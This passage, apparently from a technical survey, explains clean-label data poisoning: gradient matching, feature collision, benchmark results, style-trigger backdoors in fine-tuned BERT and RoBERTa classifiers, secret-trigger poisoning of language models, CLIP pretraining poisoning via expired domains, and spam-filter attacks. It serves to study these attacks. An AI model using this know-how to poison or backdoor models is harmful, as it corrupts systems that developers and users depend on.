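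Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiplier of 0.1 and an average poison gradient of (1, 1), one step lowers both weights by 0.1 and lowers the target's loss under the attacker's class by about 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7.

In a real attack, the clean images also contribute to the gradient. Suppose they make up 99% of the data and their average gradient is (−0.02, 0.01), which on its own would slightly raise the target's loss under the attacker's class. The average over all the data is then (−0.0098, 0.0199). Its inner product with g_t is positive, at 0.05, so the step still helps the attacker. If the clean gradient were ten times larger, the inner product would be negative and the poisons would be too weak to outweigh the clean images. A few poisons can therefore matter most when the network already fits the clean images well and their gradients largely cancel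 out.

Gradient matching does not need the features to stay fixed, because g_t and g_p cover the weights of every layer. In the example, the step changes both the early layer and the head, and each change brings the target closer to the attacker's class. The attack thus makes use of changes in the early layers, which would undo the effect of feature collision.

What gradient matching does need is for the alignment to survive at weights the attacker never saw. Let g be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, γ the angle between g and g_t, and c a bound on how quickly g_t can change as the weights move. A training step of size α then changes the target's loss under the attacker's class by at most

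−α‖g_t‖‖g‖cos γ + (c/2)α²‖g‖².

This is negative if cos γ is positive and α is less than 2‖g_t‖cos γ/(c‖g‖). Geiping and colleagues use a bound of this kind to prove that g_t shrinks to zero if the steps are small enough and the alignment stays above a fixed positive level.

The proof assumes that the alignment lasts, and a zero gradient does not guarantee a low loss. The evidence that real victim models behave this way comes from experiments. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase in one trained on clean data.

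Geiping and colleagues tested ten random combinations of target image and class on CIFAR-10, training eight newly initialised victim models for each. They poisoned 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and the look-ahead method 42.5%. When they kept the rest of their procedure but replaced the gradient-matching objective, success fell to 3.75% with Bullseye Polytope's objective and 1.25% with feature collision's.

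On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with changes of at most 8 steps flipped the target in eight of ten tests on ResNet-18, with one victim per test. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so this budget is about half of the images in the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

### Changes to the victim's training

Data augmentation (here, random crops and flips) can disrupt gradient matching if the attacker ignores it. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 100% when neither side used augmentation and 32.5% when only the victim did. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied the same kinds of augmentation while making the poisons.

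The attack can still succeed when some of the poisons are removed. Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's ImageNet training data, including half of the poisons, and all five attacks still succeeded. When they removed 70%, three of five succeeded.

He et al. tested poisons made on a ResNet-18 against victims trained with different recipes, using a 1% budget and a bound of 16 steps. Gradient matching succeeded 73% of the time with the standard recipe, and slightly more often when the victim used the Adam optimiser or hid random patches of each image. Only Mix-Up, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, clearly weakened the attack, which still succeeded 58% of the time.

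Changing the network's design made a bigger difference. The same poisons succeeded 68.5% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 43% on VGG11, two other image networks. They succeeded 36% of the time on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer started from pretrained weights, so its result reflects those weights as well as its design.

He et al. also proposed computing the target's gradient at nearby weights where the attack works worst, so that the poisons depend less on one exact set of weights. This raised the attack's success rate by about five to seven percentage points on each of the four designs.

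Poisoning succeeds less often when the attacker knows neither the network's design nor its training recipe. Google's Cloud AutoML trains a model on a customer's data without revealing either. Poisons from the look-ahead method, making up 0.5% of CIFAR-10, succeeded there in just over 15% of cases. Geiping and colleagues also tested one set of ImageNet poisons there, allowing pixel changes of up to 32 steps, which is enough to be visible. The poisons changed the target's classification in one of five runs.

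Evidence on other recent models is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, a newer attack that perturbs training examples chosen with influence functions. It changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training. However, in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training text and taught language models trained from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt that never appeared in that text. Neither result is a success rate for classifiers, but the second shows that indirect poisoning can work on language models trained from scratch.

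### Success depends on the pixel limit and the target

Tighter pixel limits weaken gradient matching, but experimenters disagree about how much. In tests on CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues, with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 73% with a limit of 16 steps per pixel to 35% with 8 steps and 10% with 4. Their success rate at 16 steps was lower than Geiping and colleagues', which they attributed to training the victim models for 160 passes through the data instead of 40.

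The undefended tests in *SAGE* cast doubt on that explanation. The victims there were also ResNet-18 networks, trained for 200 passes on the same number of poisons, and the attack succeeded in 95% of trials at 16 steps and 75% at 8. With 20 trials per setting, chance could explain some of the difference at 16 steps, but it could hardly explain the gap of 40 percentage points at 8. Other details of how the experimenters made the poisons or trained the victims probably matter too.

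The choice of target matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, retraining a ResNet-18 from scratch eight times per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight runs and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

When they ranked airplanes in much the same way as in their frozen-extractor test, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the hard targets and 94% on the easy ones. The 94% figure probably overstates the attack's effect. This time they did not require clean models to classify the targets correctly, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes.

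The gap between easy and hard targets was wider when less of the training set was poisoned. Dogs are among the easier classes to attack, and with 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack flipped over 95% of both easy and hard dog images. At 0.1%, it flipped 66% of the easy ones and 26% of the hard ones. On VGG-13, an older design, even poisoning 1% succeeded on only 9% to 22% of the hardest images, depending on the class the attacker wanted.

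These tests also show that matching features sometimes works on networks trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope flipped about two-thirds of the easy targets on VGG-13, but none of the hard ones. Against VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it succeeded between 34% and 75% of the time, depending on the targets and the class the attacker wanted. Gradient matching succeeded between 25% and 94% of the time there.

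Geiping and colleagues got a similar result on a six-layer network with a loose bound of 32 steps. Bullseye Polytope's objective reached 79% and feature collision's reached 52.5%, both far above their scores on ResNet-18. The network was shallower and the bound looser, so the test cannot separate their effects. Either way, retraining every layer is not a dependable defence against poisons that match features.

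## Transfer learning and training from scratch under the same test

Most success rates for frozen extractors and for networks trained from scratch come from separate experiments, with different pixel limits, network designs and numbers of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues published a benchmark in 2021 that standardises many of these details. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a classifier with a frozen extractor is far easier to poison than a network trained from scratch if the attacker knows the extractor, but somewhat harder if the attacker does not.

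### How the benchmark works

Every attack in the benchmark must use the same randomly chosen list of targets and base images. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, and the backdoor attacks may use any 5-by-5-pixel patch as a trigger.

For transfer learning, the researchers pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with different classes from CIFAR-10. They then froze the feature extractor and trained a new linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images (250 per class), 25 of which were poisons. The attacker had one ResNet-18. In the white-box test the victim used the same extractor, and in the black-box test it used a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 that the attacker had never seen.

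The from-scratch test trained one network of each of the three designs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 500 poisons. The transfer learning test also used 1% poisons, but its training set had only 2,500 images. This smaller set is realistic because developers reuse networks when they have little data. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on those 2,500 images reached only 60% test accuracy, compared with 80% for one with a pretrained feature extractor.

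In the transfer-learning test on Tiny ImageNet, the victim's extractor was trained on the first 100 classes and its new head on the other 100, with 250 poisons. The attacker had a VGG16, and the black-box victims were a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch test, the victim was a VGG16 trained on all 200 classes, again with 250 poisons. The researchers ran 100 trials per test, except in the from-scratch test, where they ran 25 to save computing time.

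The table gives success rates in percent. "Known" and "unknown" refer to the frozen extractor.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known | Tiny ImageNet, unknown | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
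| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The clean-label backdoor adds noise that makes the base images harder to classify, then stamps a patch on them so that the network learns to rely on the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a form of feature collision in which the poisons match the features of a patched image but show no patch. Neither attack did well in any setting under these limits.

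### Knowing the extractor decides the comparison

When the attacker knew the extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the best attack on networks trained from scratch averaged 26%. The difference in dataset size may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the transfer test with all 50,000 images and 500 poisons, feature collision still succeeded 18% of the time against a known extractor, compared with 1.3% against networks trained from scratch.

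When the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, training from scratch seems somewhat more vulnerable than transfer learning. Both CIFAR-10 tests included two designs that the attacker didn't have, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. When the victims trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, an average of 16.5%, compared with 45% on ResNet-18, which the attacker did have. With frozen VGG11 and MobileNetV2 extractors, no attack exceeded 9.5%. The 7-point gap between 16.5% and 9.5% is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though not large.

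The attack probably did not cause all of that 9.5%. The two black-box designs misclassified a little under a quarter of the test images even when trained on clean data. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2% or 3% of targets would be put in the attacker's class without any poisoning.

The protection from an unknown extractor is weaker than the table suggests, for two reasons. The researchers did not run gradient matching against frozen extractors, since its inventors had not proposed it for them. And the attacker in the table built poisons on a single network. In a further experiment on the CIFAR-10 transfer task, Schwarzschild and colleagues built them on several designs at once:

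| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision, one design | Feature collision, several designs | Convex Polytope, one design | Convex Polytope, several designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

These are success rates against unknown extractors. The bottom row is unrealistic because the attacker's class has only 250 images in the whole training set, the same as the number of poisons. But 50 poisons built on several designs did better than gradient matching's average on unfamiliar designs, though with twice the share of the training data poisoned.

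For a developer, then, the source of the extractor matters more than the decision to reuse one. If the developer downloads a popular public network and freezes it, the attacker has white-box access, or close to it if the attacker can guess which few networks the developer might have chosen.

### The Tiny ImageNet exception

Bullseye Polytope should do badly against a network trained from scratch, because the features it relies on do not exist when training starts. It succeeded only 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, more often than gradient matching. With 25 trials, the standard error on the 44% is about 10 percentage points, so chance could explain the lead over gradient matching but not the difference between the two datasets. Xu and colleagues also got high scores for Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet with the same network design.

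The budget may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The 250 poisons are only 0.25% of the images, a smaller share than on CIFAR-10, but they all come from one class of 500 images. The attacker therefore controls half of that class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. However, Xu and colleagues got their high scores by poisoning only 0.05% of the images, or a tenth of one class.

A likelier cause is that small classes have fewer clean images near the target to keep it in its own class. The network's design may contribute too, since Bullseye Polytope also flipped easy targets on a VGG-13 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The two experiments do not separate these causes.

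The exception also does not show that an unknown extractor is safer than training from scratch by the full margin between 10.5% and 44%. Part of that margin may arise because the victim trained from scratch was a VGG16, the design the attacker had, while the black-box extractors had other designs. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list on the benchmark's website a 32% success rate for feature collision against unknown extractors on Tiny ImageNet, but their paper gives 2% in two tables, so the website's figure is probably a typing error.

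### Why the original success rates were higher

Before designing the benchmark, the researchers re-created each attack's original experiment and changed one thing at a time. The original experiments differed in the network used, the layers trained and the number of poisons. The feature-collision test used 50 poisons and updated every layer of a small AlexNet, while the Convex Polytope test used five poisons and a frozen ResNet-18. The clean-label backdoor test trained a narrow ResNet from scratch with 500 poisons, and the hidden-trigger test retrained the last layer of another AlexNet with 800.

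| Experiment | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 steps | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
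| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim of a design the attacker lacks | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

(Convex Polytope's original victim was already a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor's victim already had a different design from the attacker's network.)

Augmentation and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values) together sharply reduced the success of every attack. The paper concludes that networks trained with SGD, the standard optimiser for image networks, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Its results support this only for the Convex Polytope attack. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD, but the difference could be due to chance.

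**Architecture.** Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when a ResNet-18 replaced the AlexNet. Few developers would have chosen an AlexNet by 2021, so the original figure was weak evidence of how the attack would perform against realistic victims.

In the original transfer-learning experiments, the victim's new training images had also been used to pretrain its extractor. For feature collision, the two sets were identical except for the poisons, as if the attacker had gained access to the data only for the last few passes of training. A real developer would usually use an extractor trained on different images.

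The 2020 draft contradicts itself about genuine transfer learning, where the extractor is pretrained on other data. It states in one place that the attacks do better in this setting, and in another that all of them except Convex Polytope do worse. The published version keeps only the second statement and concludes that proper transfer learning "may be less vulnerable". That fairly describes the drops from the original set-ups, but the extractors in this test were ResNet-18s, and switching to a ResNet-18 had by itself already cut the success rate of feature collision to 4% and of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 18%. Both attacks did somewhat better than that with an extractor pretrained on other data. Only the clean-label backdoor, which was designed for training from scratch, did much worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that separate pretraining data protects a developer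 whose extractor the attacker knows.

The researchers enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000 while keeping 1% of it poisoned. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92% and feature collision's from 46% to 78%. In the benchmark's transfer setting, Convex Polytope peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and fell to 4% with 500. Convex Polytope may have weakened because a larger training set has more clean images near the target that keep it correctly classified, but the extra poisons evidently made up for this in other attacks.

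Flipping the target image left to right cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%, so success on one stored image overstates the threat to a physical object that cameras see from many angles.

To estimate how many images one attacker could plausibly supply, the researchers also searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied 5 to 14 images, depending on the class. By that measure, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 budget of a tenth of a class is already generous. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class would be only 0.01% of the images.

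### Which targets are vulnerable

Averages over random targets also hide the gap between hard and easy ones. Xu and colleagues predict which targets are which without running an attack, mainly from the fraction of the time that clean models classify an image correctly during training:

EPA = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘₙ(x) = y].

Here fₘₙ is the model from training run m after n passes through the data, and y is the image's true class. One car image with an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) of 0.999 changed class in 22% of attacks, and another with an EPA of 0.68 changed class in 90%.

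The final model's confidence can't replace EPA as a predictor of whether an attack will succeed. Xu and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a model classify airplanes as birds, comparing airplanes with very high EPA to others with somewhat lower EPA. After training, clean models were on average more than 99.8% confident about both groups. Gradient matching succeeded on 47% of the airplanes with very high EPA and 91% of those with somewhat lower EPA. Images that the network learned late or kept forgetting remain vulnerable even when the final model classifies them with high confidence.

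Adding more poisons did not remove the difference. On ten hard targets, success rose from 64% with 1% of the data poisoned to 78% with 2%, then fell to 73% with 5%. Ten easy targets needed much less poison, and poisoning 0.1% of the data flipped them 70% of the time.

EPA works better for picking out extremes than for ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, where it explained about 2% of the variation. EPA failed on Tiny ImageNet, where one set of gradient matching attacks succeeded on 66% of the targets predicted to be hard and 25% of those predicted to be easy. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few for the networks to fit well, which makes their predictions erratic during training.

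EPA also ignores which class the attacker wants, and this matters. For ships, the average success rate was 93% towards the easiest class and 67% towards the hardest. To capture this, the researchers measure how large a single training step on the target itself would have to be to produce the attacker's class:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = yₚ},

where w is the weights of a clean model, yₚ is the attacker's class, and g is the gradient of the target's loss when yₚ is the label. Anyone who has the weights can find δ by trying step sizes and halving the interval each time. For ships, δ averaged 0.085 towards the easiest class and 0.119 towards the hardest. The order was wrong for horses, whose easiest class had the larger δ.

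The altered weights also give a minimum share of the data that must be poisoned. Training on the clean images pulls the weights away from any state in which the target is misclassified, and there must be enough poisons to cancel that pull. For ships, the minimum averaged 0.23% of the data when the attack aimed for the easiest class and 0.34% when it aimed for the hardest. Reaching the minimum is necessary but does not guarantee success.

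Against hard targets, Xu and colleagues' best results were 50% with a known frozen extractor (Bullseye Polytope) and 47% with training from scratch (gradient matching) on airplanes, one of the more resistant classes. The benchmark's averages for the same network design are much further apart, at 85% and 45%. That large gap may not hold for every target or training recipe, because the targets were chosen differently in the two sets of experiments, and Xu and colleagues trained from scratch for 40 passes instead of 200.

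### Text classifiers fine-tuned from language models

Developers of text classifiers commonly start from a pretrained language model and update all its layers on their own labelled texts. Recent clean-label attacks on these classifiers are mostly backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger to training texts that already carry the desired label, without changing the label. This does not require matching features, so the attacker does not need the pretrained weights.

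The attacker needs the classifier to rely on the trigger. A glowing film review already contains enough evidence for the label "positive", so a model can fit it without using an added phrase. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) therefore puts triggers into the texts that a substitute model rates as least likely to belong to their own class. In those texts, the trigger is the most useful clue to the label.

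They poisoned 2% of the training texts in three datasets: long film reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and comments labelled as hateful or clean. That is between about 140 and 450 texts. They tried four triggers, namely a fixed sentence, a meaningless short word, a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. Three victims were pretrained language models, fine-tuned for two passes. The fourth was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, trained from scratch for 20 passes. Averaged over all datasets and triggers, their results come to:

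| Victim | Randomly chosen texts | Texts the substitute found least likely |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 58% | 61% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 42% | 72% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 49% | 76% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 19% | 61% |

The fine-tuned models were harder to poison than the LSTM when the attacker was careless, but BERT and DistilBERT were easier to poison when the attacker was careful. Some of the low scores are artefacts. Several RoBERTa runs with randomly chosen texts ended with a classifier no better than guessing, or with the same 86.0% accuracy on the comments, which suggests that training had failed. The pattern remains if the comments are left out, as BERT goes from 47% with the careless attacker to 76% with the careful one, and the LSTM goes from 59% to 65%.

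The substitute model was a fine-tuned BERT, so Kirci and Gursoy checked whether this favoured attacks on similar models, using the fixed-sentence trigger. On the long reviews, the success rate against the LSTM was 16% whether a BERT or another LSTM had chosen the texts. The comparison still mixes the effect of pretraining with those of model size and design, because the LSTM had only 32 hidden units and was less accurate than the other models on clean data.

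A fine-tuned model can also learn much subtler triggers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) uses a single feature of style as the trigger, such as informal language with internet slang. The attacker asks a large language model to rewrite training texts with that feature, keeps their correct labels, and uses a substitute classifier to choose the most effective rewrites. At test time, the attacker rewrites any text the same way to get the chosen label.

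With 5% of the training set poisoned and old-fashioned wording as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against a fine-tuned RoBERTa on all three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and guessing the age group of bloggers. Accuracy on clean texts changed by less than two percentage points. The result shows that pretraining does not prevent such attacks, but You and Lowd did not test a classifier trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether pretraining makes them easier.

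They also checked whether the poisons were clean by asking seven native speakers to judge the sentiment of about 20 texts from each attack. The judges agreed with the label for 93% of ordinary reviews and 93% to 100% of the new poisons. Agreement was only 18% for an older attack that rewrites sentences into a fixed structure, because the rewriting had often destroyed the original meaning. It was 69% for another older attack, which inserts a fixed sentence. Kirci and Gursoy used versions of both older attacks, so some of their attacks' success may also come from texts that no longer fit their labels.

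### Poison in the pretraining data

The attacks described so far leave the pretrained network clean. An attacker who poisons its pretraining data can affect every developer who later reuses the network, even if their own training sets are clean.

The best-studied case is CLIP, whose image encoder developers often reuse as an extractor. CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web, without any class labels. For a batch of pairs, let fᵢ be the feature vector of image i and cᵢ that of its caption. Training lowers

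−log [exp(fᵢ·cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·cⱼ/T)],

where T is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between captions, along with a matching term that compares each caption with all the images. The loss is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. In effect, each caption serves as the image's label.

A targeted attacker exploits this by pairing the target image with captions that name another class. A backdoor attacker does the same with many images that contain a patch. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that the backdoor attack needs as little as 0.01% of the pretraining pairs and the targeted attack 0.0001%, or one pair in a million. These budgets are far below those in the benchmark, but the attacks are not clean-label,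 because a caption that names the wrong class acts as a wrong label, like the one on the mislabelled copy in the one-shot attack.

For captioned data, a poison can sensibly be called clean if an honest reader would accept the caption as a description of the image. The low budgets above don't indicate how many such poisons an attacker would need. Some encoders learn from images alone. Without labels, every image would count as clean, so the definition must instead require a poison to look like an image a curator would keep.

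The way an attacker gets into a web collection affects which of these rules apply. Collections such as LAION-400M store web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Someone who buys an expired domain can therefore replace the image at an address but not the stored caption. According to the estimate cited in *SAGE*, such a buyer could control 0.01% of the collection, which would match the backdoor budget. The same estimate covers COYO-700M, where 0.01% would be about 70,000 pairs. If an old caption happens to name the desired class, the buyer could serve the target image under it, but a filter that compares images with captions might catch the mismatch. To keep the poison clean-label, the buyer would have to serve an image that fits the old caption and hide the poison in its pixels.

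## Linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers on given features

A classifier that works directly on words, pixels or table columns has no learned features, so an attacker cannot poison it by making learned features collide. Correctly labelled poisons can still ruin it, as researchers showed ten years before Shafahi and colleagues named clean-label poisoning.

### Spam that contains the words of legitimate mail

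Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked the SpamBayes filter. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and the organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it occurs in the two kinds of mail:

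P(w) = r_spam / (r_spam + r_legit).

Here r_spam is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and r_legit is the same share for legitimate training messages. A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message into one number between 0 and 1. By default it accepts messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure". Like a linear model, it adds up evidence from separate words, although the calculation is not strictly linear.

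Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.05, strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.51, and the word no longer helps distinguish spam from legitimate messages. The same attack raises the score of a rarer word, found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, from 0 to 0.91 (before the adjustment for rare words). Names of people and products are often this rare.

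Adding a word to the attack messages raises that word's score and hardly affects the others, so an attacker who wants to block mail in general should include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack is conspicuous, though, because 204 attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail together.

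They also tested a targeted version, in which a contractor tries to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to 5,000 clean ones. (They give this as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6%.) When the attacker had guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A partial guess is often enough because the spam scores of the words in the attack rise a lot, while those of the words the attacker missed fall only slightly.

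In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song had already suggested adding innocent features to real attack traffic, so that a system trained to recognise such traffic would also block normal traffic. According to Nelson and colleagues, the three did not test this on a real system.

These attacks exploit a difference between what the labeller judges and what the model measures. A person judges whether a message is unwanted advertising, which doesn't depend on what words the sender adds at the bottom, but the filter only counts words. The attacker therefore doesn't have to hide the changes or keep them small, and has much more freedom than someone poisoning photographs.

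### How far a small pixel change can reach

A collision requires two inputs that look different to the labeller but are close together in the model's feature space. A classifier that works directly on pixels does not amplify small changes as a deep network does.

With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual perturbation bound lets each value change by 8/255, so the greatest distance a poison can move from its base example is

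√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

A nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space uses this kind of distance. Suppose the target and the base example differ by 51 steps out of 255 at every value. They are then 11.1 apart, and the poison can close at most 16% of the gap. If the nearest clean image of the target's own class is 9 away, the best poison is still 9.4 away and the prediction stays the same. With one neighbour voting, the attack can succeed only if the nearest image of the attacker's class is less than 1.74 further from the target than the nearest image of the target's own class. Such targets are already close to being misclassified. Adding more poisons doesn't help with other targets, because the same limit applies to each poison.

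If several neighbours vote, an attacker may need to get more than one poison close enough to the target. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, show that even an attacker who can choose labels must replace a number of neighbours equal to about half the winning class's lead in votes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is probably easier to poison if it uses features from a pretrained network. In the InceptionV3 experiment, Shafahi and colleagues brought each poison about as close to its target in feature space as the two closest training images were to each other. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would probably have given the target the poison's label almost every time.

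For a linear model on pixels, a distance of 1.74 can be large. The model gives an image x the score s(x) = w·x + a. An attacker who wants to lower a base example's score darkens the values with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so all the small changes push the same way. The greatest possible change in the score is

(8/255) × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If every weight has size 0.02, the sum is 61.4 and the score can move by 1.93, enough to take an image from +1 to −0.93. The decision boundary is 0.9 away from this image, even if the nearest image of the other class is 10 away.

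However, giving a poison the same score as the target does not produce a true collision, because images that differ in thousands of pixels may get different scores once retraining changes the weights. If the poison and target instead have nearly the same learned features, a new head can separate them only with very large weights.

What the attacker gains is a poison that the model fits badly, which makes retraining react to it more strongly. In logistic regression, a training step of size α on a poison p changes the target's score by

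α(1 − q)(p·t + 1),

where q is the probability the model gives to the poison's correct label, which is also the class the attacker wants for the target. If the base example scores +3, then 1 − q is 0.05. Lowering its score by 1.93 raises 1 − q to 0.26, so the poison pulls more than five times as hard.

But the poison raises the scores of clean images in the target's class as well as the target's, because pixel values are never negative and the dot product of almost any two photographs is therefore positive. Training on those clean images then pushes the scores back down. This is probably one reason why it would be hard to flip a linear pixel model's prediction for a chosen photograph using only a few poisons with a tight pixel limit.

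### Flipping chosen points without raising the error rate

Attackers who submit emails or table rows often face no equivalent of the pixel limits in image attacks, so they can place a point almost anywhere, provided its label is correct. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) analyses what such an attacker can achieve.

They assume that the true labels follow some rule h* that belongs to the class of rules the learner considers, such as all linear classifiers. The attacker sees the training set S and the target x, then adds any number of points with the labels that h* gives them. A target is attackable if some set of additions P makes the learner A misclassify it. The attackable rate is the probability that a random test point is attackable:

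Pr[ some P labelled by h* gives A(S ∪ P)(x) ≠ h*(x) ].

The attacker may add nothing, so the attackable rate is never below the ordinary error rate. Blum and colleagues call a class of rules robustly learnable if some learner can, with enough data, make the attackable rate as small as desired. The learner must do this with high probability for every true rule in the class and every data distribution.

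The same attacker can hardly raise the overall error rate of a learner that picks any rule in the class that fits all its training data. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, set out the proof:

1. The poisons' labels agree with h*, so at least one rule in the class fits the clean examples and the poisons together.
2. The attacker has removed nothing, so the rule that the learner picks must also fit all n clean examples.
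3. With high probability, every rule in the class that fits the clean examples has an error rate of at most a constant times (d/n) · log(n/d).

The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one.

Step 3 applies to whichever rule the attacker steers the learner towards, but these rules may make different mistakes. An attacker who knows the target can choose poisons that lead to a rule that is wrong at that point, and different poisons for another target. Almost every input may therefore be misclassified by some poisoned model, even though each model misclassifies few inputs.

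Blum and colleagues illustrate this with rules that label one interval between 0 and 1 positive and everything else negative. Suppose every point is actually negative and the training examples lie at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. One learner labels the longest interval that fits the data as positive. Here that is the gap from 0.5 to 0.9, so the learner is wrong on 40% of inputs if they are spread evenly.

The attacker wants the learner to misclassify the point 0.1, which lies in the gap from 0 to 0.2. The attacker adds three correctly labelled negative examples at 0.35, 0.6 and 0.75, which cut every other gap to at most 0.15. The gap from 0 to 0.2 is now the longest, so the learner labels 0.1 positive. The attack also halves the error rate, from 40% to 20%, so a developer who checked accuracy would have reason to keep the new data. With enough poisons, the same method works on every point that isn't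 in the training set, however large that set is.

A more cautious learner chooses the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. In this example it labels everything negative, and no correctly labelled example can change that. When the true interval is not empty, the learner's interval always lies inside it, and correct positive examples can only extend it towards the true ends. The attackable rate therefore equals the error rate, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m for m training examples. Both learners fit their data perfectly, and they differ in vulnerability only because they choose differently among the rules that fit.

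### Linear classifiers

With two or more features, no learner can protect linear classifiers in every case against an attacker who can add unlimited correctly labelled points. Blum and colleagues' proof is easiest to picture with three features and data on a sphere. The true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle. Points on or inside the circle are positive, and the rest of the sphere is negative. All the training data and test points lie on the circle.

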